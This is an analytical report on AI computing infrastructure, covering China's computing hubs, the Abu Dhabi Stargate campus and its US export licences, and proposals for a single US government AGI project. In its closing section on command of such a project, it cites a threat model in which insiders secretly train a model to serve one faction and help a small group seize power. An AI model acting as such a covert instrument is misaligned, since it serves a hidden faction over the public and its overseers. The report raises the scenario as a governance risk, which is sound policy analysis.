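Location matters, though probably less than critics suggest. Guo cites market estimates that the west has 32.6 per cent of China's AI computing but only about 11 per cent of demand. He attributes the gap to delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. Such delays would rule out controlling vehicles but hardly matter for chatbots or training. Distance would be a better explanation if western centres with good chips and competent staff still struggled to find work. DeepSeek's reported plans for a gigawatt of capacity in Ulanqab suggest that serious customers will go there.

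Speculative building made all of this worse. Study Times describes local governments that rushed to secure land and resources as an "entry ticket" to the industry and bought chips before looking for customers, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026). Guo compares the approach to property development, where the owner completes a building and then waits for tenants. Many operators can't provide the technical support that AI customers expect. The losses fall on local state companies, and ultimately on local governments, which still had 6.5 trillion yuan of hidden debt at the end of 2025.

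### How the authorities have responded

In its 2021 plan for the hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, Beijing already told officials to prevent a rush that would leave supply and demand out of balance. On a visit to Ulanqab on 16 October 2026, President Xi Jinping warned against blind competition and projects that ignored local conditions. The November roadmap supports clusters of more than 10,000 chips, but in an "orderly" manner. The repetition suggests that the earlier warnings did not work. Local officials still have strong reasons to build, and Beijing itself is preparing to spend trillions of yuan.

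The authorities are also trying to find users for existing computing capacity. In April 2026 the industry ministry promoted "computing banks", to which owners would lend idle capacity, and online "supermarkets" where small companies could buy it. Ying Zhiwei, an executive at the chipmaker Hygon, said such a bank needs a common unit to measure the capacity of very different machines, according to UDN's *按量付費 算力銀行 降低中小企業門檻*.

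The national network has the same difficulty. By the end of 2025 its trial platform monitored 1,129 sites but could schedule only 110,000 petaflops, about 7 per cent of the country's AI computing. Monitoring has since grown to more than 60 per cent of computing power, according to the headline of People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026). Monitoring a data centre is much easier than sending work to it, which requires the owner's agreement, compatible software and a fast link. Scheduling can match an idle western site with a customer who doesn't mind the distance, but it doesn't help if the site is idle because customers don't want to use its chips.

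Supporters hope that the network could eventually let several sites work together on one model. Liu Yunjie, a leading network engineer, cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single site, according to Ginger River Review. If this held at large scale, scattered clusters would become far more valuable. But his laboratory develops such networks, and a test with a modest number of similar chips would be weak evidence of how well a frontier training run would work on mixed hardware.

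Some academic evidence points to benefits. Dong, Dong and Ma (2026), in *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素*, compared listed companies between 2014 and 2023 and found that the plan increased their use of data, particularly among large firms. They measured data use partly by having language models analyse the companies' annual reports, so the result may reflect what managers wrote as well as what they did. Their data end less than two years after the plan's launch, before most of the AI centres opened.

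### Whether China has a central project to build advanced AI

The way Chinese computing sites work gives little support to the idea that China has a single national AI project. Americans who want such a project for their own country often cite competition with China, and some assume that Beijing already has one.

| Question | Centre built by a local state company | Private AI company's own campus |
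|---|---|---|
| Who owns the land? | The state, which grants a right to use it | The state, which grants a right to use it |
| Who pays? | The local state company and its banks, with public support | The company and its investors, often with local incentives |
| Who owns the chips? | Usually the local state company | The company, or a firm that rents them to it |
| Who decides what runs on them? | The operator and its customers; a platform may send jobs | The company, within Chinese law |
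| Who guards the site? | The operator, under national security rules | The operator, under national security rules |
| Who bears the loss? | Largely local public finances | Shareholders and lenders |

The case for a central project rests mostly on hardware. In June 2026 the State Council called for faster construction of very large AI clusters, and Xi has described the computing network as an important decision of the party leadership. The following month the supercomputer maker Sugon completed what its chairman, Li, calls in People's Daily the country's first cluster of 100,000 AI chips made entirely with Chinese technology (Li 2026, *打通算力应用“最后一公里”*). It has as many chips as Argonne's planned Solstice. Li does not give its total speed, and he has a commercial interest in promoting it. If officials reserved a machine like this for one team, they would have the beginnings of a state frontier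 project.

The government can also put pressure on private companies. In 2025 the industry ministry asked Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to explain why they bought Nvidia's H20 chips instead of Chinese ones. Companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and 748 had done so by the end of 2025. State funds hold stakes in some developers, and a national AI investment fund created in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan. These powers give the government considerable influence over which chips companies buy, what their products may generate and who can raise money, but this is different from deciding what a laboratory should research next.

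The developers' search for chips is strong evidence against a central project. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, is reportedly planning its own campus. In November, Moonshot was trying to rent Nvidia's most advanced chips in Europe, according to UDN's *陸拚資料中心建設、赴歐搶算力*, citing CNBC. A government concentrating the country's resources on one effort would be unlikely to leave one of its best teams looking for computers abroad while hundreds of state-backed centres had spare capacity. The obvious explanation is that the spare capacity is the wrong kind and nobody is in charge of the whole network.

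Official policy also gives companies the leading role in research. The June meeting that called for larger clusters told officials to support companies' basic research and "frontier exploration". Most of the effort, though, goes into spreading AI through factories, offices and public services. Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a state industry research centre, expects running finished models to account for 85 per cent of AI computing by 2030, according to 24 Chasa. A network designed to run finished models would look much like the present one, with many sites, many users and close attention to price.

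A secret programme could also exist, particularly in the armed forces, and public documents would not reveal it. But it would need tens of thousands of good chips, which are scarce in China, and experienced researchers, whose absence from the leading companies would be noticed. The public record shows a centrally planned building programme and an industry under heavy state influence, but no known common laboratory, research budget or scientific director. The Chinese government could unify the work faster than the US government could, since it controls the banks and telecoms companies and faces few courts able to stop it. It would have to merge rival teams that have done well by competing, and move most of their work onto chips they have so far tried to avoid.

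## The Abu Dhabi campus and American export licences

The United Arab Emirates is building an AI campus near Abu Dhabi that it hopes will reach five gigawatts. The US government owns none of it but has considerable influence over it, because the campus depends on American chips and US export rules determine who can receive them. In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring separate licences for the Emirati government, eight American companies and G42, the Emirati company leading the project. G42's approval expires in April 2027. Iranian attacks have led Emirati officials to reconsider putting so much computing in one place.

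### What is being built

The American and Emirati governments announced the campus in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and brother of the Emirati president, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's other investors include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات*.

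The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. G42 is building it with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. Everything beyond that gigawatt is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies a similar figure to all five gigawatts. That would be only $6 billion per gigawatt, about a seventh of the cost implied by the Columbia Business School figures. Even for a single gigawatt, $30 billion looks low, perhaps because it leaves out some of the chips.

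Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* reports that the structures for the first 200 megawatts were up in February 2026, according to ALEC, the contractor. By August, Khazna, the Emirati company building the data centres, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and expected to hand over capacity before the end of the year, one of its executives said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year, but 200 is the safer figure because it matches the buildings Khazna described.

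No known announcement confirms that any of this capacity is running. According to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), the Emirati ambassador to Washington said in May that the first advanced chips had reached the UAE, but he did not say how many or where they would go. OpenAI already serves Emirati customers from chips in local data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026), but those chips could be at older sites.

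| Question | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| Who owns the land? | The Emirati side; terms not public |
| Who pays? | G42 leads the investment; the partners' shares are not public |
| Who owns the chips? | Not public |
| Who decides what runs on them? | OpenAI and Oracle as operators, within Emirati law and US export rules |
| Who guards the site? | The companies and the Emirati armed forces; division of duties not public |
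| Who bears the loss? | Probably G42 and its investors first, but this depends on unpublished contracts |

### Land, power and capital from the Emirates

The National reports that the Emirates used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used 3. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much as all the country's existing data centres. The five-gigawatt campus would raise national demand by about a quarter.

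State-backed companies are building the extra supply. One project combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver a steady gigawatt from 2027, and costs $6.1 billion. Another is a one-gigawatt gas plant built for data centres, with $980 million in financing. That is about $980 per kilowatt, compared with $3,600 for the gas plants planned at Piketon, though the Emirati figure may not cover the plant's full cost. The two projects would supply less than half the power the full campus needs.

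The Emirati government's control of its utilities speeds up this work. It also lets the state direct the campus without owning all of G42.

The UAE's investments also give it influence well beyond Abu Dhabi. MGX, a state-linked investment company that Tahnoon chairs, has raised $49 billion for an AI fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. Emirati investors own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) points out. OpenAI will therefore operate a site for a country that is also one of its investors.

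### From individual licences to a list of approved users

Under the earlier system, a company needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to the Emirates. The published volumes are incomplete:

- In May 2025 Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement could allow 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42.
- Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had licences for chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, for its own Emirati data centres.
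- The Commerce Department announced the same month that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements that it did not publish in full.

In standard Nvidia racks, 35,000 chips would draw about 50 megawatts, a quarter of the campus's first 200 megawatts. If the Emirates received 500,000 chips a year, it would take about seven years to fill the campus's five gigawatts, even if every chip went there. The licences could therefore determine how quickly the whole project proceeds.

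The July 2026 rule removed that limit for approved users. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the general licence requirement for AI chips but exempts a shipment if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. It sets no cap on quantity.

| Approved for AI chips without a licence | Limits |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
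| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless renewed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

MGX is not on the list, but the department says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the company. Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Ordinary licence applications also go to the Defense and Energy departments, so the new process involves fewer agencies that might object. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce official said there would no longer be room for debate within the administration.

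State-owned companies are excluded from the list, but they can still get much of the benefit as customers. ADNOC, the state oil company, has agreed to use OpenAI's models on computers inside the country, though it would need a licence to receive the chips itself.

### What happens in April 2027

Under the rule, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. EnterpriseAM found that export control experts had never seen such a requirement and did not know how the companies could meet it. Registering a company in Delaware would be easy, but selling a majority stake would transfer control of an Emirati national champion.

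Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Bloomberg reported exploratory sale talks in September, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, a weak source. G42 has not confirmed a plan.

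American ownership would make G42 less attractive to some of its customers. G42 sells "sovereign AI", computing that foreign governments and companies can supposedly use without giving up legal control of their data. US courts could demand that data from an American G42, as they can from American cloud companies in Europe. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise" this pitch. He is probably right about customers who mainly want to avoid American law, though Stargate UAE's customers will already depend on two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle.

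If G42's approval lapses, the effect on the campus will depend on who receives and uses the chips. OpenAI and Oracle could keep importing for themselves, because their approvals do not expire. G42 could not avoid its own expiry by asking a ministry to order chips for it, because every end user must be on the list. Chips already in the country would keep working, but they will need replacing within several years. The United States therefore has most of its bargaining power before each large purchase, and loses some of it whenever it approves an unlimited quantity.

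The Emirates have bargaining power too. Nvidia and the American cloud companies want the sales, G42's American shareholders want it to keep its chips, and US AI developers want Emirati investment. An abrupt refusal to renew would hurt all of them, so Washington is more likely to use the deadline to seek concessions than to cut off G42's access to chips.

### The investment promised in return

Reuters reports that the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States in exchange for chips. The White House said in May 2025 that the Emirates would build, finance or invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the first export licences under the deal matched planned Emirati investments dollar for dollar.

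Meeting the condition on size could take about $280 billion, if the Emirates had to match five gigawatts at Paducah's cost. They could comply for much less if a minority stake in a data centre counts as matching the whole building. Neither government has published how matching will be counted, and the July rule does not make the chips conditional on matching investment.

The Emirates have also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in energy and manufacturing as well as AI. That is about $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the Emirates' annual economic output. The ambassador says a trillion dollars is "already invested", but that figure probably includes assets that Emirati funds have held for years, and it is a poor guide to how much new computing Americans will get.

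The full bilateral agreement is not public either. Outsiders do not know how many chips have arrived, how the partners will divide them, which security conditions survived the July rule, or what happens if the Emirates fall behind on their investments. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export controls lawyer, told EnterpriseAM that the links between the deals are also unknown. Without this information, neither Congress nor the public can judge whether the United States got enough in return.

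### The case for letting the chips go

Supporters argue that selling American chips gives Washington influence that China would gain if Washington refused. In 2024, under American pressure, G42 removed Huawei equipment and gave up its stake in ByteDance. The Emirati ambassador says the country is "all in on American tech". G42's actions are better evidence of this than his assurance, because they were costly and came before the current approvals.

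The Emirates may not have been able to buy what they needed from China, where good chips are scarce and Beijing wants the country's own data centres to use them. Chinese suppliers could still have built smaller sites, and might compete better in a few years. Supporters therefore have a stronger case for selling enough chips to keep the Emirates as a customer than for removing every limit.

The July rule also cites Emirati export controls and an American export control officer's presence in the country. It treats Emirati support in the war with Iran as further evidence of a close partnership. Michael Sobolik, of the conservative Hudson Institute, told the Journal that being a good partner against Iran does not show that the Emirates can keep a data centre secure. His distinction is fair, since the war showed which side the country was on but did not test how well G42 screens its staff or customers.

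### Diversion, jurisdiction and strategic capacity

Critics worry most about China obtaining the chips. The Emirates are a major trading hub, and according to the new rule, illicit procurement networks could exploit their transport links. Freifeld reports that the rule adds the country to a group of close American partners, in which it is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes. Senator Elizabeth Warren has cited reported concerns about diversion to China. None of these points shows that anyone has diverted chips from the Abu Dhabi campus.

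Large-scale smuggling from a single campus should be fairly easy to detect, because inspectors can count the server racks. Remote use is harder to police, because a customer can rent computing time without receiving any chips, and US export rules have generally not treated that as an export. Companies headquartered in China still need a licence to receive the chips themselves, even at an Emirati address, as Mondaq explains. To close the rental gap, Washington would need conditions on G42's customers and regular access to its records, but the published rule includes neither.

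Using American operators reduces the risk, but the site remains under Emirati jurisdiction. The Emirati government could order an inspection, restrict electricity or detain staff, and the official responsible for national security also controls the landlord. Someone with physical access might also try to copy model weights. OpenAI and Oracle could protect themselves by limiting what they store there, though a campus without the best models would be worth less to the Emirates.

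Other critics object to putting so much computing abroad. At five gigawatts, the campus would have almost five times as much power for computing as Amazon's New Carlisle site does now, and chips in Abu Dhabi are not available to American laboratories in a crisis. Supporters reply that American developers are short of electricity, so some of those chips might otherwise sit unused until a data centre was ready. This argument is good for the first phase but weaker for later ones, which will compete for chips with American sites that should have power by then.

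The dispute also involves President Trump's finances. Four days before his second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company's executives. The payment makes an independent review more important, though it does not prove that Trump changed the policy in return. The administration issued the rule without public comment.

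### Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres

Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain in March 2026, after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. Amazon said drones had directly struck the two Emirati sites, damaging the buildings and disrupting their power. Its cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September. Khazna says all its data centres kept running.

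That March Iran's Revolutionary Guards also declared the regional operations of 18 American technology companies, including Oracle and Microsoft, legitimate targets, according to 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked. There are no known reports of a strike on the campus. In October a former Revolutionary Guards commander again threatened the region's data centres.

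Six people told Reuters in September that the Emirates were revising the plan. The first phase would continue with some extra protection, but the rest would probably become a network of smaller sites around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences and electronic jamming, and might put military data inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

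Spreading out the sites would limit the damage from any one attack, but each would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Separating them would do little harm to serving AI models, which is the use the ambassador emphasises when he says the campus could reach half the world's population. It would be a much bigger problem if OpenAI wanted to train a frontier model there. American officials would also have more places to inspect, some of them underground or next to Emirati military systems.

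Ordinary commercial property insurance usually excludes war damage, so G42 and its investors would probably have to pay for damage to the campus's buildings, and whoever owns the chips would have to replace them, unless the Emirati government has promised to cover the loss. It has not announced such a guarantee.

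## Proposals for a single US government project to build advanced AI

In the American programmes described so far, the government supplies land, permits, licences or research money, and companies decide how to develop frontier AI. Some authors want the government to direct that development as well, by merging the leading developers, hiring them as contractors, taking half of their shares or seizing them outright. The government has done none of these things, and in September 2026 it settled for a voluntary agreement on safety checks. The better arguments for a government project concern security and democratic control. The need for funding is a weak argument, because four American companies already spend about three times as much in a year as the largest budget that Epoch AI's researchers considered for such a project.

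### Merging, contracting, buying in and seizing

The best-known forecast of a government project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people. The leading companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay private and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Once the most dangerous period had passed, they could go back to selling civilian products.

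In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. It proposed long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the military's highest priority rating for their supplies, which would put the programme's chip orders ahead of everyone else's. These proposals were more modest than the programme's name suggests, and did not include a state laboratory or a government takeover.

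There was no atomic industry in 1942, so the Manhattan Project had no owners to buy out, and the Army was the only customer for the bomb. An AI project, by contrast, would have to hire or absorb companies that already have vast numbers of paying users. The Genesis Mission avoids that problem by leaving companies to develop the leading general-purpose models.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own shares instead. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) calls it the first federal bill to give the public a stake in AI. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company that earns at least $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing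 infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. A public fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission would exercise their voting rights. The president would nominate the commission's members from a list provided by Congress.

Half the votes would let the commission block many decisions, but it could not run a research programme without support from other shareholders. Its influence would probably shrink, because the fund must pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. Most AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, the public's stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent in a decade. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), an announcement from Sanders's office, says the companies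 would bear any losses, which is only partly right. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fall in their price would cut the fund's value and the payments people had come to expect.

Others support smaller public stakes. According to the bill's summary, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) cites reports that senior administration officials had held early talks with both companies about shares or a split of profits. No agreement is known to have followed.

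The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the AI companies control a weapon of mass destruction and that the state should take them without paying their owners. He wrote the piece partly to distinguish his plan from the French nationalisations of the 1980s, when the government paid shareholders heavily. However, the US Constitution requires compensation. Sanders's office values half of the industry at $7 trillion, so buying all of it would cost about $14 trillion, nearly half of annual US economic output.

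| Approach | Who would own the companies? | Who would direct the research? | Who would bear the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger (Aschenbrenner) | Private owners, perhaps in a joint venture with the government | The head of the merged project, under government authority | Mostly taxpayers, if they pay for the chips |
| Contracts (the Commission) | Their present owners | The government sets the goals; companies do the work | Taxpayers, for the work they fund |
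| Shares (Sanders) | The public fund and private shareholders, half each | Managers, subject to the commission's votes | The fund and the other shareholders |
| Seizure (Ackerman) | The state | The state | The former owners at first, then taxpayers |

### How large a project could become

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates what such a project could build by the end of 2027. It bases the budget on the share of gross domestic product (GDP) spent on earlier projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year, and NASA received 0.8 per cent at the height of the Apollo programme. The same shares of GDP in 2025 would be about $122 billion and $244 billion. The estimate assumes spending of the larger amount each year for three years.

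| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buy computing equipment | 80% of $244 billion a year for three years | $586 billion |
| Allow for better chips | Each dollar buys 30% more computing than a year earlier | Worth $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Convert to speed | 22 billion operations a second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
| Train for 100 days | 8.64 million seconds at 40% of top speed, doubled for less precise arithmetic | 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |

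The arithmetic is correct, and the speed equals that of about 17 million Nvidia H100s. In a second estimate, Berg and Ho ignore the budget and assume that the government pools most of the Nvidia chips in the country. They project the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, which would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. That agrees with their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, though one passage gives 3 × 10²⁹.

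The estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts looks much too low. An H100 server draws about 1,275 watts per chip, so 27 million H100s would need 38 gigawatts including cooling. Newer chips are more efficient, which on the estimate's own assumptions roughly halves the total to 18 or 19 gigawatts. The 7.4 figure seems to come from multiplying that total by the 40 per cent utilisation rate. But that rate measures how much arithmetic a chip does compared with its theoretical maximum, and a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity. A rough check using Blackwell chips, which each do the work of about 2.5 H100s and need about 1.4 kilowatts, gives 15 gigawatts for the whole project.

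The difference undermines the paper's conclusion that power would be much less of a problem than chips. That conclusion relied on 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants planned for 2027 and an estimated generation cost of about $8 billion. At the price per kilowatt announced for Piketon, 18 gigawatts would cost about $65 billion. The government could move the project to the front of the queue for turbines, but other buyers would then wait even longer.

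Private companies have also changed the comparison since 2025:

| Computing resource | Power | H100 equivalents | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cluster for GPT-6 Astra | At least 0.14 GW | At least 250,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| One-gigawatt campus of Blackwells | 1 GW | 1.8 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Project with an Apollo-sized budget | 10–12 GW | 17 million | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Pooled American Nvidia chips, end of 2027 | 15–19 GW | 27 million | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |

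These figures use Berg and Ho's assumptions about training, so they are better for comparing sizes than for describing what any company has done. The pooled project would have about a hundred times as many chips as the Astra cluster and need as much power as 15 to 19 campuses the size of Amazon's at New Carlisle. Yet the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 equals about 2.4 per cent of the GDP that Berg and Ho used. An Apollo-sized budget would add only about a third to that spending, though not all of the spending is for AI.

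A government could concentrate the country's AI chips on one project. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest developer four or five times as much computing and bring progress forward by about a year. They don't count what everyone else would lose. Most of those chips would otherwise be used to answer users' requests or by other developers, so a 100-day run on all of them would shut down much of the country's commercial AI. A government would be unlikely to attempt that outside a war, and in a war over Taiwan it might be unable to get new chips.

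The end of 2027 was an ambitious date because developers need time for smaller test runs before they attempt a very large one. It is even less realistic now because no project has begun. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that private growth in computing, investment and power could continue to 2030 anyway. A national project might therefore gain the United States a year or two, which matters only if the lead is very valuable.

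### Whether the government will have to step in

Aschenbrenner thinks the US government will start a project almost automatically once officials see that AI decides military power. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts his premises about the technology but denies that a government takeover follows from them. It notes that electricity, aerospace and the internet stayed largely private despite their great military value. A reader replied that none of those industries had a single step as hard and as easy to monitor as enriching uranium. Training a frontier model may be such a step, since it takes a huge cluster.

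The reply is right about the cluster, but a choke point makes both regulation and nationalisation easier. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a small institute, adds that rising costs should reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two developers. The government can also get what it needs through defence contracts. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year or two away, but as of December 2026 the US government is supervising separate companies and shows no sign of merging them.

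### Security

Aschenbrenner argues that security alone justifies a project and that the government must run it. In his view, China will try to steal the most advanced models, no private company can stop a determined intelligence service, and only the government can guard the data centres and vet and monitor staff strictly enough.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports his first two premises by claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Outsiders cannot verify this claim, but the threat from insiders is plausible. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee who had allegedly hidden a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. The government has not said that a foreign state was behind it.

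He also has to assume that the government can protect one project but not several. Forethought sees no reason to accept this, because officials could provide security to each company or require it by law. One project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it employed more people than the separate companies had, spies might also have more ways to infiltrate it.

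The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that a single government project would keep its work secret. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, despite military guards and censorship. The Soviets still needed years to make plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough chips. The risk of theft is a strong argument for government help with security, of the kind later sections describe, but a weak argument for merging AI developers into one project.

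### Racing between companies and between countries

Competing companies are under pressure to release models before testing them properly. Merging the companies into one government project would remove some of that pressure. It would also combine their chips, which could lengthen the American lead over China and allow the project to use part of that lead for safety work. Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI began to accelerate its own development and officials had to make hard decisions every week.

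The first part of this argument is fairly good, because one management can pause more easily than five. However, teams inside a project could still compete, and companies sometimes compete to look safer or expose each other's mistakes. The second part is much less certain, because it assumes that China's pace stays the same. Forethought expects a central American project to push China to speed up, and doubts that US leaders could easily pause a project they had presented to the public as a way to beat China. China has no known project of this kind, and an American one would give the Chinese government a good reason to start one.

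A rival could also try to stop the project, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They reason that a state that expects another to gain a decisive advantage from AI has little to lose by acting first, that large training sites are hard to hide, and that damaging a project is easier than protecting it. The rival might begin with spying and cyberattacks, then strike data centres if those failed. They call the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and warn that a Manhattan Project for AI would invite such attacks.

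Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show that a state at war will attack this kind of target. They are weaker evidence that China would attack a data centre in Ohio in peacetime, when it would risk war with a nuclear power and could not be sure of stopping the work. Covert sabotage seems far more likely. Private companies that come close to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could also provoke an attack, so keeping development private would not remove the danger. But a public project that openly aimed to reach superintelligence first would leave Beijing in less doubt about American intentions, and putting the chips in one place would make them easier to attack.

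### Who would be in command

Aschenbrenner argues that democracies should not let company executives command superintelligence, because it would be the most powerful weapon in the world and democracies do not let executives command such weapons. He trusts courts, elections and military law far more than the companies' own governance arrangements, which he says collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

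Forethought's main objection is that a merger would put the government and the only leading developer under the same control. Today, rival companies have the expertise and motive to expose a developer that misuses its models, and they compete to sell their best systems widely. A single project could keep its best system for itself, and someone inside could train it to secretly serve one person or faction, with few outsiders able to detect this. In the worst case, a small group could use the system to seize power permanently.

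Aschenbrenner's appeal to established institutions works only if those institutions can see what the project is doing. Most of Congress knew nothing about the Manhattan Project, and neither did Harry Truman until he became president. To avoid repeating this, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. But confirmation happens only once, while judges, members of Congress and independent testers would need regular access to the models for years. That access would conflict with the secrecy that was part of the programme's main purpose.

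Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but stresses how unsure it is. The conclusion depends heavily on which danger worries the reader most. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks it is 50 per cent might accept a large concentration of power to get a body that could order everyone to stop. They might also argue that every separate project is another chance to build something uncontrollable.

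Some designs fall between one project and several. Forethought suggests that a central project could handle only the initial training and safety tests, then share slightly older models with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This second design looks better than a merger because it keeps most of the benefit of a shared way to slow development while letting rivals continue to watch each other.

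### Competition and slow administration

Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" versions, in which it takes shares or a portion of the profits. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work, whereas when the government part-owns an industry, officials have to choose which firms and technical methods to support. A government with a large stake in OpenAI would also have a financial reason to protect it from competitors. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

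His argument is strongest against a merger, because the leading American companies have tried different methods and copied whatever worked, while a single project would have to decide early which methods to drop. It is weaker against a small stake without voting rights, which would change the distribution of profits more than the research.

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies, saying that the country had at least five major developers and that others would take the place of any that failed. A single national project would have no other developer to take its place if it failed.

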